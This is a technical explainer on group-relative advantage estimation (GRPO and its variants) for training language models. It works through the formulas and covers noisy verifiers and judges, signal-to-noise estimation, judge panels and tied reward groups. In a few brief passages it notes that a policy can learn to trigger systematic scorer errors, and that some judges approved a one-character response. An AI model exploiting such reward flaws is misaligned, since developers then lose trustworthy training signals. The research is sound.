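# Group-relative advantage estimation with noisy and subjective rewards

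## How group-relative advantages are computed

Group-relative advantage estimation is a reinforcement learning technique for training language models. The trainer samples several responses to the same prompt, scores them, and compares each score with the group's average. Training then makes responses that score above the average more probable and those below it less probable. The best-known method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced for mathematical problems in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The developers of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, later paired GRPO with automatic checks of correctness. Most open reasoning models now rely on reinforcement learning from such checks, with GRPO or another algorithm, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of what happens when the scores are wrong. Developers now also apply the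 same calculation to tasks without answer keys, using scores from AI judges or from people who disagree with one another.

### From a score to an update

The model being trained is called the *policy*, and it defines a probability distribution over responses to any prompt. In one training step, the policy generates G responses to a prompt (the *group*), an outside source assigns each response a number (its *reward*), and an optimizer adjusts the model's parameters. The gradient of a response's log-probability is the direction to move the parameters to make that response more probable. The update is a weighted sum of these gradients, where a positive weight makes a response more likely and a negative weight makes it less likely. These weights are the only training signal, since the model is never shown a correct solution.

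The simplest option is to weight each response by its reward. This works on average but is inefficient. Suppose a judge scores eight responses between 6 and 9 out of ten. All eight weights are positive, so the update tries to raise the probability of every response, and the one scored 6 becomes less likely only because the update raises the others more. Subtracting a *baseline*, an estimate of the policy's average reward on this prompt, turns rewards into *advantages* that are positive for better-than-average responses and negative for worse ones.

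Subtracting a baseline from the reward does not change the expected update. Because probabilities always sum to one, the gradients of the log-probabilities average to zero over everything the policy might write, and they still do when multiplied by a constant baseline. A sensible baseline also lowers the update's variance. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) traces this argument to Ronald Williams's work of 1992.

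Before GRPO, the usual algorithm was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which gets its baseline from a value model, a second network that learns to predict rewards. Shao and colleagues objected that the value model is typically about as large as the policy, so it uses a lot of memory and computation, and that it has to be accurate at every token (the word fragments that make up a response), although the reward normally arrives only at the last one. GRPO drops the value model and uses the group's mean reward as the baseline. With 64 responses per question, Shao and colleagues raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. They also pointed out that group comparison suits reward models, which learn from comparisons between answers to the same question.

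The group mean includes the reward of the response being assessed, though strictly speaking a baseline should not depend on that reward. Bay and Yearick show that this hardly matters, because subtracting the full mean gives exactly (G − 1)/G times the advantage that comes from leaving the response out. With eight responses, every advantage shrinks to 7/8 of its size, and a slightly higher learning rate makes up the difference.

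### The formula, worked through

GRPO adds one more operation. After subtracting the group mean m, it divides by the group's standard deviation s:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s

Every token of response i receives the same advantage Aᵢ. The full training objective also limits changes to the policy through clipping and a KL penalty. Clipping removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set fraction, commonly 20%, based on one batch of samples. The KL penalty keeps the policy close to a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. Shao and colleagues set the penalty's coefficient to 0.04, but the default is now zero in Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, an open-source implementation.

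Suppose a group contains eight responses to one problem, and two are correct. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and an incorrect one earns 0, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The squared deviation is 0.5625 for each correct response and 0.0625 for each incorrect one. These average 0.1875 across the group, so the standard deviation is √0.1875 = 0.433. Each correct response gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each incorrect one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58.

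*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues, 2025) gives a closed form for the advantages when k of G responses are correct: +√((G − k)/k) for a correct response and −√(k/(G − k)) for an incorrect one. For groups of eight, the formula gives the following values.

| Correct out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
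| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.433 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 or 1 | 0 | none | none |

Rare outcomes get the large weights. In a group of eight, a lone success has an advantage of +2.65 and a lone failure has an advantage of −2.65. No reward, however extreme, can produce an advantage of greater magnitude, because the maximum for a group of size G is √(G − 1).

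Real code may give slightly different figures. The open-source training library verl computes the standard deviation with a PyTorch function that by default divides by G − 1 rather than G (the "sample" standard deviation). For two correct answers out of eight, the standard deviation is then 0.463 instead of 0.433, and the advantages are +1.62 and −0.54. This shrinks the advantages by the same 6.5% in every group of eight, so it only alters the step size. verl also adds 0.000001 to the denominator, so the advantages in a unanimous group are zero rather than undefined.

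### What a uniformly harsh judge does

Suppose someone transforms every reward in a group in the same way, from r to ar + b, with a positive. The mean becomes am + b and the standard deviation becomes as. Then, as the proof in *MO-GRPO* (2025) runs,

(ar + b − am − b) / (as) = (r − m) / s

and the advantages are exactly what they were. For example, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, reward a correct answer with +1 and an incorrect one with −1. With two correct out of eight, the mean is now −0.5 and the standard deviation 0.866, and a correct response still gets 1.5/0.866 = +1.73.

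*ViRA* (2026) states that this invariance holds within each group, so the factor a and the shift b may differ from one prompt to the next. A judge that scores every answer to legal questions two points too low, or that squeezes all essay scores into the range from 4 to 6, produces the same advantages as a generous judge whose scores are spaced in the same proportions. *SetGRPO* (2026) reports that four such transformations caused no systematic change in the training coefficients in a numerical check on frozen groups of responses. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation cancels the shift b, but the factor a still multiplies every advantage.

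Dividing by the group's standard deviation removes the size of the differences within a group along with the units. *ViRA* gives an example in which eleven of twelve responses score the same and the twelfth scores lower. However small the gap, the twelfth gets an advantage of −3.32, while a plainly wrong answer in a group where half the answers are right gets only −1. If the gap is a scoring error, the division magnifies it.

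The proof covers a harsh or lenient judge only if the judge changes the scores linearly. A judge that gives full marks to anything decent compresses the top of the scale, which changes the advantages. Right-or-wrong rewards avoid this problem because any two numbers give the same advantages, as long as the correct answer gets the higher one.

Errors that differ between responses do not cancel. In the earlier group with two correct answers, if the checker rejects one because it reads "0.5" where the answer key has "1/2", only one response in eight counts as correct. The rejected answer's advantage drops from +1.73 to −0.38, so the update discourages a right answer. The other correct answer rises to +2.65. Even the six incorrect responses, which were marked accurately, move from −0.58 to −0.38. If the checker instead accepts one incorrect response, that response rises from −0.58 to +1.29, and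 the two correct ones fall to the same value.

With graded rewards, a single bad score can do more damage. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) analyses what happens as one reward in a group grows without limit. In a group of eight with ordinary rewards of 0 and 1, a glitch that records one reward as 1,000 gives that response an advantage of 2.65, which looks unremarkable in a log. The other seven responses all get advantages of about −0.38, whether they are right or wrong, so the model learns almost nothing about the difference between them.

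### How far one group moves the policy

For right-or-wrong rewards, Bay and Yearick add up the weighted directions and get a compact result. Write d₊ for the average direction of the correct responses and d₋ for that of the incorrect ones. In the worked example the update is

(2 × 1.73 × d₊ − 6 × 0.58 × d₋) / 8 = 0.433 × (d₊ − d₋)

For any group with both correct and incorrect responses, the GRPO update equals s(d₊ − d₋), where the multiplier s = √(k(G − k))/G is again the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update points from the incorrect responses towards the correct ones, and s is largest, at 0.5, when the group splits evenly. Bay and Yearick call s the length of the update, but that length also depends on the length of d₊ − d₋. The identity is exact for the first update after sampling, without clipping or the KL penalty, and their proof covers only two-valued rewards.

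Single advantages reach 2.65 in a group split seven to one and only 1 in an even split, but the multiplier on the whole group's update is smaller for the lopsided group, at 0.33 against 0.5. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes GRPO as responding most strongly to prompts that are almost decided. This is a common misreading, since it holds for single advantages but not for the multiplier. Without division by the standard deviation, s, the multiplier would be s², or 0.11 for the lopsided group and 0.25 for the even one. Dividing therefore favours very easy and very hard prompts relative to not dividing, which *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls a difficulty bias.

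The GRPO variant Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right") subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. It also stops dividing each response's loss by its length, which had weakened the penalty on long wrong answers. DAPO, from Yu and colleagues, keeps the division by the standard deviation but replaces groups that are all correct or all incorrect with fresh samples. It also raises the upper clipping limit, averages the loss over tokens instead of responses, and changes how it scores responses that are too long.

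### Where rewards come from and how they go wrong

This arithmetic is the same wherever the rewards come from. A *verifier* marks a response right or wrong, typically by comparing the final answer with a key or by running a program against tests. A *reward model*, trained on human or AI preferences, gives any response a numerical score. A *judge* is a general language model prompted to score or compare responses. A *rubric* breaks the judgment into weighted criteria, which a judge then marks one by one. People can also rate responses directly, but training produces too many for this to be practical. Each round of sampling in the DAPO experiments, for example, produced 512 × 16 = 8,192 responses. Human ratings therefore tend to be used indirectly, as training data for a reward model.

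Liu and colleagues argue that the KL penalty is needed with a learned reward model, which is reliable only near the kind of text it was trained on, but that a rule-based verifier removes this concern. Gupta and Joshi's survey suggests that this view of verifiers is too confident. Rule-based checkers reject correct answers in unexpected formats, unit tests accept faulty programs, and some judges have approved a response that consisted of a single colon.

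*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) treats every observed reward as a corrupted copy of a true one. This assumption is natural for arithmetic but stronger for questions on which thoughtful people disagree, where there may be no single true reward. With that reservation, three defects in rewards matter for the group comparison.

*Noise* is scoring error that varies from response to response. It is random if it does not depend on the response once the true quality is fixed, and systematic if it follows some property such as format or length. Gupta and Joshi emphasize this distinction because a policy can learn to trigger systematic errors but not random ones. Subtracting the group mean also cancels part of a random error. If a verifier accepts a fraction f of incorrect answers and rejects a fraction n of correct ones, the average reward is f for an incorrect answer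 and 1 − n for a correct one. The subtraction removes the f common to both, leaving a gap of 1 − f − n instead of 1.

*Ties* are identical rewards within a group. Tied responses get the same advantage, so none is reinforced more than the others, and a group in which all the rewards tie produces no update. The responses may be equally good, or the scale may be too coarse to separate them, as when a judge with a five-point scale gives every response a 4.

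*Miscalibration* means that scores do not track quality consistently. One judge's 8 may be another's 6, or the step from 8 to 9 may take far more improvement than the step from 4 to 5. When a single judge marks the whole group, a constant offset or stretch cancels, as the proof above shows. Uneven steps remain, as do differences between judges who mark different responses in the same group. The defects also interact. For example, rounding scores to whole marks can hide small random errors, but it creates ties.

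## Measuring how noisy a reward is before training on it

A scoring error of half a point does little harm when the responses in a group differ by three points, but a lot when they differ by a tenth of a point. So before training, a trainer needs to know how large the errors are relative to the real differences in quality within a group. To estimate this, the trainer scores the same response several times, scores rewordings that keep its meaning, checks a sample of scores against trusted labels, and compares the resulting error with the spread of quality in groups that the policy produced.

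### How often the advantage has the correct sign

The *signal-to-noise ratio* (SNR) of a group is the variance of true quality within it divided by the variance of the scoring error. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) use it in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* to work out how often a response's advantage has the sign that its true quality would give it.

Suppose each score is the response's true quality plus an error with variance σ², and that the errors are independent of one another and follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Subtracting the group mean leaves the true gap between the response and the group, plus the response's own error, minus the group's average error. The response's own error makes up 1/G of that average, so the variance of the leftover error is

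(1 − 1/G)²σ² + (G − 1)σ²/G² = (1 − 1/G)σ²

For eight responses this is 7/8 of σ². The sign comes out wrong only if the leftover error points against the true gap and is larger than it. For a response whose true quality lies one standard deviation from the group mean, the true gap divided by σ is √SNR, so

P(correct sign) = Φ(√SNR / √(1 − 1/G))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard Gaussian distribution that lies below x. With eight responses and an SNR of 1, the value in brackets is 1/0.935 = 1.07, and Φ(1.07) = 0.86. The table also gives the result for a response only half a standard deviation from the mean, which halves the value in brackets.

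| SNR (G = 8) | Correct sign, one standard deviation from the mean | Correct sign, half a standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.86 |

Chance would give 0.5. Zheng and colleagues call the one-standard-deviation figure optimistic, because most responses lie closer to the mean. Larger groups don't make individual signs more reliable. At an SNR of 1, the probability of a correct sign is 0.86 with eight responses and 0.84 with an unlimited number, because the main obstacle is the error in the response's own score.

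Real errors often violate the assumptions. If a judge favours long answers, its errors correlate with length, so advantages with the wrong sign keep pushing the policy towards longer answers instead of cancelling over many groups. Zheng and colleagues also warn that errors on responses to the same prompt are correlated. They expect this to lower the effective SNR, but whether it does depends on how the errors are shared. If a lenient judge raises all eight scores equally, subtracting the group mean removes the error. An error that affects only the three responses containing a table remains after the subtraction and shifts those three advantages together.

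With right-or-wrong marks, by contrast, even a fault common to the whole group can do damage. If a checker can't read a certain notation and every answer in the group uses it, the checker rejects them all, and the correct answers look the same as the incorrect ones. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, measured this dependence in 24,998 groups of eight answers that a small Qwen model gave to math problems. The checker errors within a group had a correlation of 0.53, so eight of them carried about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. The correlation was close to zero for answers with units attached and 0.59 for symbolic expressions. Xin cautions that hard prompts may produce more checker errors across all eight answers, so the figure doesn't prove that the errors remain dependent once the prompt is fixed.

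### Repeats and rewordings

The simplest test is to score one response several times and compute the variance of the scores, but its result is also the easiest to over-interpret. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) points out that repeated samples at one prompt measure only the randomness in how the judge generates its output. Much of that randomness depends on the sampling temperature. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) lowered the temperature of 11 essay-marking judges from 0.7 to 0, which removed between 38% and 100% of the variance across repeats, depending on the judge.

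Zheng and colleagues compared how much scores vary when judges rescore the same text and when they score reworded versions of it. They wrote 60 travel plans of high, medium and low quality, each for a party of two, three, five or eight people with conflicting wishes. They made 55 variants of each plan by changing the order in which it discusses the travellers, the position of evidence, the phrasing or the formatting, without changing the itinerary or which constraints it satisfied. Three judges scored all the variants from 1 to 10 and scored each unchanged plan five times, all at temperature 0. The variances for the high-quality plans for eight travellers were as follows.

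| Judge | Variance over exact repeats | Variance over rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 0.19 | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.49 | 1.22 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.00 | 1.46 |

Gemini-3-Flash gave identical scores to identical inputs in every condition, so a trainer who chose a judge by repeatability would have picked it, but its scores on these plans were the most sensitive to presentation. In one case, changing only the order in which a plan discussed three travellers raised its score from 3.5 to 5.5. The other two judges varied between repeats, but across all three, rewording the medium- and high-quality plans for eight people produced about 2.6 times as much variance as repeating the same input. Part of the variation under rewording arose because the judges weighted the travellers' interests inconsistently.

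The rewording variance is the better estimate of σ², because the responses in a real group differ in presentation as well as in quality. If σ² is 1.46, the SNR reaches 1 only when true quality within the group has a standard deviation of 1.2 points out of ten. The estimate is still rough, because Zheng and colleagues built their variants to cover many kinds of change, and presentation would affect the judge's scores less if a policy's responses all followed one template. Rewordings also miss any bias that applies to every version of a response, such as a tendency to score expensive hotels higher.

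Rule-based verifiers allow a stricter version of the test that needs no human labels. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote reference answers to math problems without changing their value, for example by adding a full stop or writing a fraction differently, so any rejection was an error. Four common verifier configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. In one of them, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures, a problem that is easy to fix. Xin also tested changes that do alter the value. One verifier allowed a relative error of 0.01%, so it accepted every answer that was off by one when the correct answer was 10,000 or more.

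Such tests find faults but don't measure how often they will occur in training, since a policy may rarely write the awkward forms. Xin's study of real groups used a different set of four rule-based configurations, and each pair disagreed about the sign of at least one advantage in at most 0.83% of groups. That is reassuring about the choice between those configurations, though all four could share the same mistake.

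### What a labelled sample adds

Detecting shared mistakes requires labels from a source the trainer trusts more than the reward. For right-or-wrong rewards, the trainer can use these labels to estimate the *false-negative rate* (the share of correct responses that the verifier rejects) and the *false-positive rate* (the share of incorrect responses that it accepts). Either kind of error can reverse the sign of an advantage, as in the earlier example of eight responses with two correct.

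*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) estimates the error rates by counting. Suppose a person labels 200 of the policy's responses and finds 120 correct and 80 incorrect. The verifier accepted 108 of the correct ones and 24 of the incorrect ones. The false-negative rate is 12/120 = 10%, the false-positive rate is 24/80 = 30%, and J, which is one minus the sum of the two rates, is 0.6.

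One summary figure cannot replace the two rates. In the example, the verifier accepts 66% of responses when 60% are correct. If the policy improved until 75% of its responses were correct, the same verifier would accept exactly 75% (0.9 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25), yet 15% of its verdicts would be wrong. Overall accuracy can also mislead. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight judges on whether a cited source supports a claim, using a benchmark in which only 18.4% of the claims had support. A judge that rejected every claim would be right 81.6% of the time but have a J of zero. In the same study, judges with similar scores on F1, a standard summary of accuracy, differed substantially in both error rates.

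The direction of the errors is hard to guess from the type of verifier. Zhu tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on checklists for short science answers and found that 4.7% of its verdicts were wrong, almost always because they were too generous. It accepted 10.4% of the points that an answer lacked and rejected 0.1% of those the answer contained. On a set of competition problems in Gupta and Joshi's survey, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. But the survey also includes a reward model that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

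The labelled responses should come from the policy about to be trained. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large grade biology answers from two models. Its J was 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B, where the 95% interval included zero. Labels from Qwen's answers alone would have hidden that the judge was nearly useless on Gemma's. The same problem arises within a single run as the policy changes. Gupta and Joshi cite a reference-free verifier that rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from strong ones. That measurement did not involve reinforcement learning, but it is a good reason to label fresh samples during training as well as before it.

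A few hundred labels give a usable but imprecise estimate. In the example with 200 labels, the usual formula for the error of a proportion gives a 95% interval for J of about 0.6 ± 0.11. The scarcer class limits the precision. If the policy is right only 10% of the time, 200 random responses contain about 20 correct ones, too few to estimate the false-negative rate precisely. El Mansouri and colleagues use a small calibration set balanced between correct and incorrect responses. Labeling equal numbers of accepted and rejected responses distorts both error rates unless the trainer reweights the counts. Errors also cluster. In Zhu's data, five of 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so Zhu computes intervals by resampling whole questions rather than single verdicts.

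All of this assumes that the labels are correct. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that people agree or that a fixed protocol settles their disagreements. That assumption is doubtful for graded scores of writing. On the four sets of English essays that Sunkavalli used, the scores of two trained human raters correlated at between 0.62 and 0.77. So some of the difference between a judge's score and a human label comes from human error or a legitimate difference of opinion.

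### Comparing the error with real groups

A reward's error variance is informative only when compared with the spread of quality within the groups used for training. A reliability score from a benchmark can't replace this comparison, because it depends on how varied the benchmark's responses are. In a simulation, Zhu held the judge's error rate at 4.72% and changed only the spread of quality among the responses. KR-20, a standard reliability coefficient with a maximum of 1, ranged from 0.01 to 0.68. Eight samples from one policy usually resemble one another more than a benchmark's responses do, so the benchmark score will tend to overstate how reliable the judge is on those samples.

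If the errors are independent of quality and of one another, the variance of scores within a group is roughly the variance of true quality plus σ². A trainer can therefore estimate the variance of true quality by scoring a few hundred real groups, averaging their within-group variances and subtracting σ². If the average is 1.5 and the rewording test gave σ² = 1.0, the variance of true quality is about 0.5 and the SNR is about 0.5. If the estimated variance of true quality is near zero or negative, the scores hardly distinguish the responses.

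Sunkavalli's data allow a fuller calculation. Twelve judges each scored 977 Portuguese-language essays three times on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The variance between essays on the same prompt was 13,716. Differences in severity between judges added 4,048, but these cancel if one judge scores the whole group. The remaining variance was 3,471 from judges' idiosyncratic scoring of particular essays and 1,877 from differences between repeats. For one call to one judge, the SNR is 13,716/(3,471 + 1,877) = 2.6, which gives a correct sign about 96% of the time in a group of eight.

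That figure is too high for training, since Sunkavalli chose essays across the whole range of human scores. If a policy's samples had half that standard deviation, the signal variance would fall to a quarter, the SNR to 0.64 and the probability to 0.80. The calculation also treats whatever the twelve judges agree on as true quality, including any bias they share.

### When averaging several scores helps

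Averaging k scores divides the error variance by k if the errors are independent, but it does not reduce an error that all k scores share. Averaging repeated calls to one judge therefore removes the variance between repeats but not the errors that the judge makes every time. In the essay data, even unlimited repeats would raise the SNR only from 2.6 to 4.0. If a judge always gives identical scores to identical inputs, repeats have no effect. Sunkavalli found that one or two calls were enough to make every judge's scores highly reproducible, but on three of the four English essay sets, even the best judge differed more from a trained rater than a second trained rater did.

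Using different judges ought to help more, provided that they make different mistakes. If the errors of any two judges have an average correlation ρ, a panel of k judges is worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven families. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 1,000 items that each had labels from 100 people. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes. However many similar judges joined the panel, the total could not exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6. On a task of choosing the better of two responses, which is closer to what reward models do, the figure was 1.99.

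The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, against 71.8% for the best single judge, although identifying the best judge requires labels. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Choosing models from different companies barely helped, and the most strongly correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60, came from different companies. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the average correlation to 0.456.

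Under the sign formula, a judge with an SNR of 0.25 gives the correct sign 70% of the time. Nine judges with independent errors would raise that to 95%, but nine judges equivalent to only 2.18 independent ones would raise it to about 78%.

Kohli's correlations may not carry over exactly to a judge ensemble used as a reward. They describe errors across separate questions, while GRPO compares responses to the same question, so subtracting the group mean cancels part of any shared error. Some of the errors are also debatable, because Kohli counts the majority label as correct. Of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, 36 were in the third of the data on which people disagreed most. A trainer considering a panel can measure the relevant correlation directly, using trusted scores for a sample of real groups. The trainer computes each judge's errors, subtracts that judge's average error within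 each group, and correlates the remaining errors between judges.

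## Handling groups with tied rewards

When all the responses in a group get the same score, the group contributes nothing to the update except through any KL penalty, yet generating those responses still takes time. *No Prompt Left Behind* (Le, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) found that generating responses took up about half the time of each training step.

Researchers have proposed many ways to replace tied groups or to draw a signal from them. Most of these methods assume the rewards are correct. But an imperfect verifier can give different rewards to equally good responses, or the same reward to responses that differ in quality, and a method that trusts those rewards can amplify the errors.

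### How often groups tie

Suppose the policy answers a prompt correctly with probability p, the responses are independent, and the verifier makes no mistakes. All G responses are correct with probability p^G and all are incorrect with probability (1 − p)^G, so

P(tied group) = p^G + (1 − p)^G

The probability of a tie is the same for p and 1 − p, so a prompt the policy solves 1% of the time ties as often as one it solves 99% of the time.

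| Success rate | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 80% or 20% | 17% | 2.8% | under 0.1% |
| 90% or 10% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 99% or 1% | 92% | 85% | 53% |

Larger groups work well for moderately easy or hard prompts but poorly for extremely easy or hard ones. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, calculate the success rate below which most groups tie. It is 15.9% with four responses, 8.3% with eight, 4.2% with sixteen and 2.1% with 32, so halving the threshold takes about twice as many responses.

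The formula holds for a single prompt. Applying it to the average success rate across prompts underestimates the share of groups that tie. If a policy solves half of its prompts 99% of the time and the other half 1% of the time, its average success rate is 50%, but 92% of its groups of eight tie.

Ties are common in real runs. In *EP-GRPO*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) logged 16,882 steps of a standard GRPO run on MATH with groups of eight. Rewards tied in 58.8% of the steps, and the share rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late. Le and colleagues found that tied groups made up between 30% and 99% of a batch, depending on the model, dataset and stage of training.

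He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, found that the share of tied groups ranged from 28% for a 14-billion-parameter model to 45% for a 0.5-billion-parameter model. They trained on 500 problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter math model had solved 30% to 50% of the time. During training, 40% of that model's groups tied (24.8% all wrong and 15.2% all correct), whereas at most 6% would have tied if its success rates had stayed in that range. Difficulty estimated before training is therefore a poor predictor of ties during training.

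Aphale and Liu report a much higher figure, 85%, which they calculated from an average success rate rather than by counting groups. They gave Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small coding model, different amounts of supervised fine-tuning (training on example solutions) before GRPO. The most heavily fine-tuned version started with the highest success rate, 18.7%, but fell to 2.0% by step 200. At that rate, the chance that all eight responses in a group fail is 0.98⁸ = 0.85, so 85% of groups would carry no gradient. Because the 2.0% is an average over 40 test problems of varying difficulty, the share of ties on those problems was probably higher than 85%. The share on the training prompts is unknown.

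It is also hard to say how much harm ties do. Across 245 training configurations, He and colleagues found that the share of tied groups in the first 100 steps explained 62% of the variance in final accuracy. But the configurations differed in model size, problem difficulty and group size. A small model on hard problems would produce many tied groups and finish with low accuracy even if the ties were harmless.

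### Errors that hide ties

If all eight responses are correct and the verifier rejects 10% of correct responses at random, it accepts all eight with probability 0.9⁸ = 0.43, so 57% of such groups get mixed rewards. In two thirds of these mixed groups, the verifier has rejected exactly one response, which gets an advantage of −2.65 despite being correct. Likewise, if the verifier accepts 5% of wrong responses, 34% of all-wrong groups get mixed rewards, and a lone accepted response gets an advantage of +2.65.

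DAPO's *dynamic sampling*, which replaces tied groups until the batch contains only mixed ones, keeps these falsely mixed groups. If 60 groups in a batch of 100 are truly all correct and 40 are truly mixed, the 10% rejection rate makes about 34 of the 60 look mixed. Ignoring the few truly mixed groups that errors turn into ties, 74 groups pass the filter, and in 46% of them every difference in reward is an error. Plain GRPO trains on the same 34 falsely mixed groups, because the filter removes only groups that had no effect on training. But refilling the batch to 100 raises their number to about 46. The problem grows as the policy improves, because more of its groups are truly all correct.

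The false advantages from random rejections average out over many groups and only add variance, but those from rejecting a particular format do not average out.

Verifier errors also distort the count of ties. If the errors are independent, the formula still works with p as the share of responses that the verifier accepts. Suppose the policy solves a prompt 99% of the time, but the verifier wrongly rejects 10% of correct responses. The acceptance rate falls to 89%, and the share of groups that tie falls from 92% to 40%, which looks like an improvement in a training log. A judge with a fine-grained scale and some randomness may produce almost no exact ties, even among equally good responses.

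Having a second verifier check rejected responses removes most of these false contrasts. If an independent verifier with the same error rate must confirm every rejection, the chance of rejecting a correct response falls to 1%, and the share of all-correct groups that look mixed falls from 57% to 8%. But wrong answers also get a second chance to pass, and a second verifier that makes the same mistakes would not help.

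### The bias from learning only on mixed groups

Even with a perfect verifier, the average baseline in mixed groups differs from the policy's true success rate. Take a prompt with p = 0.1 and groups of eight. Across all groups, an average of 10% of responses are correct, but 43% of the groups are all wrong and drop out. In the mixed groups that remain, the average baseline is

(p − p^G) / (1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G) = 0.1 / 0.57 = 0.176

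Before any division by the standard deviation, a correct response in a mixed group at p = 0.1 therefore gets an average advantage of 0.824 instead of 0.9, and an incorrect one gets −0.176 instead of −0.1. At p = 0.9 the bias reverses, and a correct response gets 0.176 instead of 0.1.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* that the average advantage in mixed groups is too low when p is below 0.5 and too high when p is above 0.5. If p is below 1/G, every mixed group underestimates the advantage, because at least one of its G responses is correct. They argue that this can make a policy learn too little from hard questions and too much from easy ones.

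The theorem is correct, but it concerns individual responses, and the effect on the whole update is different. At p = 0.1, mixed groups also contain more correct responses than usual, 17.6% instead of 10%. Without division by the standard deviation, the update is s²(d₊ − d₋), in the notation used earlier. The average of s² over mixed groups is 0.138, while the corresponding factor in the exact gradient is p(1 − p) = 0.09. The average update from a mixed group therefore points in the right direction and is about 1.5 times as large as the exact gradient. Counting the tied groups as zeros brings the average down to 7/8 of the exact gradient, the same harmless factor that Bay and Yearick identified. Hard prompts therefore do not lose influence overall, even though their individual correct answers are under-rewarded.

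The proposed correction, History-Aware Adaptive Difficulty Weighting (HA-DW), keeps a running estimate C of the policy's success rate over recent batches. If a group's share of correct responses p̂ is below C, HA-DW multiplies the advantages of correct responses by exp(|p̂ − C|) and those of incorrect responses by exp(−|p̂ − C|). If p̂ is above C, it swaps the two factors. In both cases it also multiplies the advantages by a constant. With C = 0.5 and one correct response in eight, the exponential factors are 1.45 for the correct response and 0.69 for the incorrect ones.

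HA-DW raised the average score on five math benchmarks by 0.9 to 2.9 points in all nine combinations of three models and three training algorithms. For Qwen3-4B trained with GRPO, the average rose from 46.5 to 48.7, whereas doubling the group size to 16 gave about 47.0. Holding C fixed at values from 0.4 to 0.6 gave 47.8 to 48.1, so most of the gain did not depend on tracking the policy's progress. These results support giving rare successes more weight, whether or not the bias explains them.

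That extra weight is risky when the verifier accepts wrong answers. If the policy solves a prompt 2% of the time and the verifier accepts 5% of wrong answers, at most 29% of the accepted responses are correct. HA-DW would give extra weight to the wrong ones too.

### Replacing tied groups

If a share t of groups ties, dynamic sampling has to generate 1/(1 − t) groups for each one it keeps, which is 1.8 groups at a success rate of 90% and 13 at 99%. Le and colleagues found that, to match GRPO's number of updates, dynamic sampling needed 2.45 times as many responses for a 1.7-billion-parameter model on MATH and 5.29 times as many for an 8-billion-parameter model on a harder dataset. On the harder dataset, the policy at first solved only about 2% of the problems in a batch, and dynamic sampling completed 32 updates with 1.5 times as many responses as GRPO used for 1,056.

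Discarding or replacing tied groups helped modestly in a comparison by He and colleagues on a 7-billion-parameter model. GRPO reached 65.0% on MATH, discarding tied groups without replacing them reached 67.1%, and dynamic sampling, which replaces them, reached 68.3% with 1.8 times as much sampling. Each figure varied by about 1.5 points between runs. The comparison used no KL penalty, so the tied groups had no effect on the direction of the update. Discarding them could only give the other groups more weight, much as a larger learning rate would.

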